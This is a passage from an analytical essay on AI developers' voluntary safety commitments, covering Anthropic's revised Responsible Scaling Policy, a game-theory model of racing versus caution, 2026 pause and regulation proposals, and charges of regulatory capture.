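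Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now consider safety promises from any lab worthless, and asks why others should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund add that a pause would have shown the world that the danger was serious. If a company reported high risk but launched the model anyway, the report would attract much less attention.

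Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and an older clause already let it lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They think an honest, weaker policy is better than a stronger one the company would not follow. But the new reports rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

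### How much was the government's doing?

Anthropic named the government's emphasis on growth as a reason for loosening a safety promise, which is rare direct evidence of how companies read government promotion of AI. But Anthropic was publicly defending an unpopular decision, and a company in that position benefits from blaming others.

The timing also suggests that competition was a factor. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed weaker safeguards only in an extreme emergency. The October 2024 version allowed them whenever a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic made that change before the presidential election, under an administration that asked companies for safety promises.

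Others followed after the change of government. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change publicly, does not raise the overall risk of severe harm and stays more protective than the competitor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier promises to pause and that Meta had also retreated from its own.

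During those years competitors improved quickly, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. Models also came closer to the thresholds, so promises that had placed no burden on developers in 2023 were about to become burdensome. Any of these changes could have led to the same revisions even under a government that still talked about safety. Governments were also moving in different directions, with California, New York and the EU making safety frameworks compulsory in the same period. Every comparable developer faced both the political change and the competition, so nobody can measure how much each contributed.

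The link to government is clearer in military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military uses of their models, although Anthropic kept the two limits that led to its dispute with the Pentagon. A company could win military contracts only by giving up its ban, so q was again negative for keeping the promise. But the reversals began before the government changed, so they are stronger evidence that companies responded to a large customer than that they responded to a new political message.

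### Why a company might loosen its promise and ask for a law

The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. A simple game shows why this position can be consistent. Two developers, A and B, each choose between being careful, which means delaying a model until its safeguards are ready, and racing. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

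| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being careful and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by being careful. It is therefore stable for both companies to be careful or for both to race, though both companies prefer the careful outcome. Let b be the chance A gives to B being careful. Being careful is then worth 4b to A, and racing is worth 3b + 2(1 − b), or 2 + b. A is careful only if b is above two thirds.

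Suppose A initially thinks the probability b that B will be careful is 0.75. Being careful is worth 3 to A and racing 2.75, so A is careful. Then the government announces that winning the AI race matters most, and A concludes that B will feel freer to race. If b drops to 0.6, being careful is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races, even though it cares about safety as much as before and faces no new penalty or reward.

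A law that imposes an expected penalty of 0.5 on any company that races would reduce the value of racing to 2.1 for A, and A would go back to being careful even if b stayed at 0.6. Since B faces the same law, b should rise too. A company in this position would drop its unilateral promise and lobby for a rule that binds both companies. By the same reasoning, Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation than it had by early 2026.

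The argument depends on one number in the table. If racing against a careful rival were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would race whatever the other did. Both would still prefer a law to a race, but the expected penalty would have to exceed 2 for each to do better by being careful whatever its rival did. A company's request for a law therefore does not show which game it thinks it is playing. A better clue would be whether it holds back when its rivals do. Anthropic has promised a serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguards at comparable cost, and that promise could one day provide such a test.

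### The calls of 2026 and the charge of capture

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each statement of support depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that outsiders could verify. None of the companies said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

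Such conditions are harder to meet when there are more competitors. Suppose a company has four rivals and needs the same two-thirds confidence that all of them will be careful. If it thinks each is 90% likely to be careful, independently of the others, the chance that all four will be is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 65.6%, which is just below two-thirds.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his proposals, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

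On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could stay under a perplexity limit while its models grew more dangerous.

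David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term describes an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones cannot. If testing and resident evaluators cost 50 million dollars a year, a developer with revenue of 20 billion would spend 0.25% of it on them, while a newcomer with revenue of 100 million would spend 50%. A company could ask for such a law out of concern for safety, to keep out competitors, or both.

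The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Fixed costs protect established companies unless the law exempts small ones. The proposed wait would mostly delay developers, including Anthropic, whose models already do much of the research.

A company's lobbying on bills is a better guide to its motives than its general appeals. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe Anthropic's policy engagement as generally positive. They criticise OpenAI for opposing SB 53, for reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political campaign group. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its request for limits should carry more weight if it also supports the bills that would impose them.

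### Promises that changed conduct

The clearest success was the Seoul promise to publish a framework, which was public, specific and had a date. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks within months of its own in 2023. Those three came before the Seoul summit, so the summit can explain at most nine of the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. The frameworks' low scores suggest that companies published a document, which anyone could check, but kept their freedom over what to put in it.

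Anthropic's own policy shows the value of detail. The company had precisely described the safeguards for its third safety level, and it says it developed better filters against weapons-related requests to meet them. It activated the safeguards in May 2025. It gave up the higher levels, which it had left largely undefined. They would also have cost far more, so vagueness may not be the main reason.

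Companies may not keep a commitment just because it is specific and easy to check. A commitment to run a bug bounty is both, but half the White House signatories had no public evidence of a bounty that covered their AI. Nobody was checking at the time, and few customers choose an AI product because its developer offers a bug bounty.

Writing a promise into law makes it harder to withdraw. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all adopted the idea of a safety framework, and the largest developers published fuller versions as the legal deadlines approached. Anthropic now has both a voluntary policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. In February 2026 it removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the voluntary policy, but the compliance framework covers all of them. Anthropic may have just wanted to avoid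 repetition, but it can no longer drop these risks from both documents without answering to a regulator.

In China, a voluntary commitment can also signal that a law is coming. Singer notes that the AI Industry Alliance's recommendations and joint pledge of 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company that signed the December 2024 commitments therefore had a reason to prepare for regulation whatever its competitors did, but the commitments set no limits on dangerous models and so gave it little guidance about the most serious risks.
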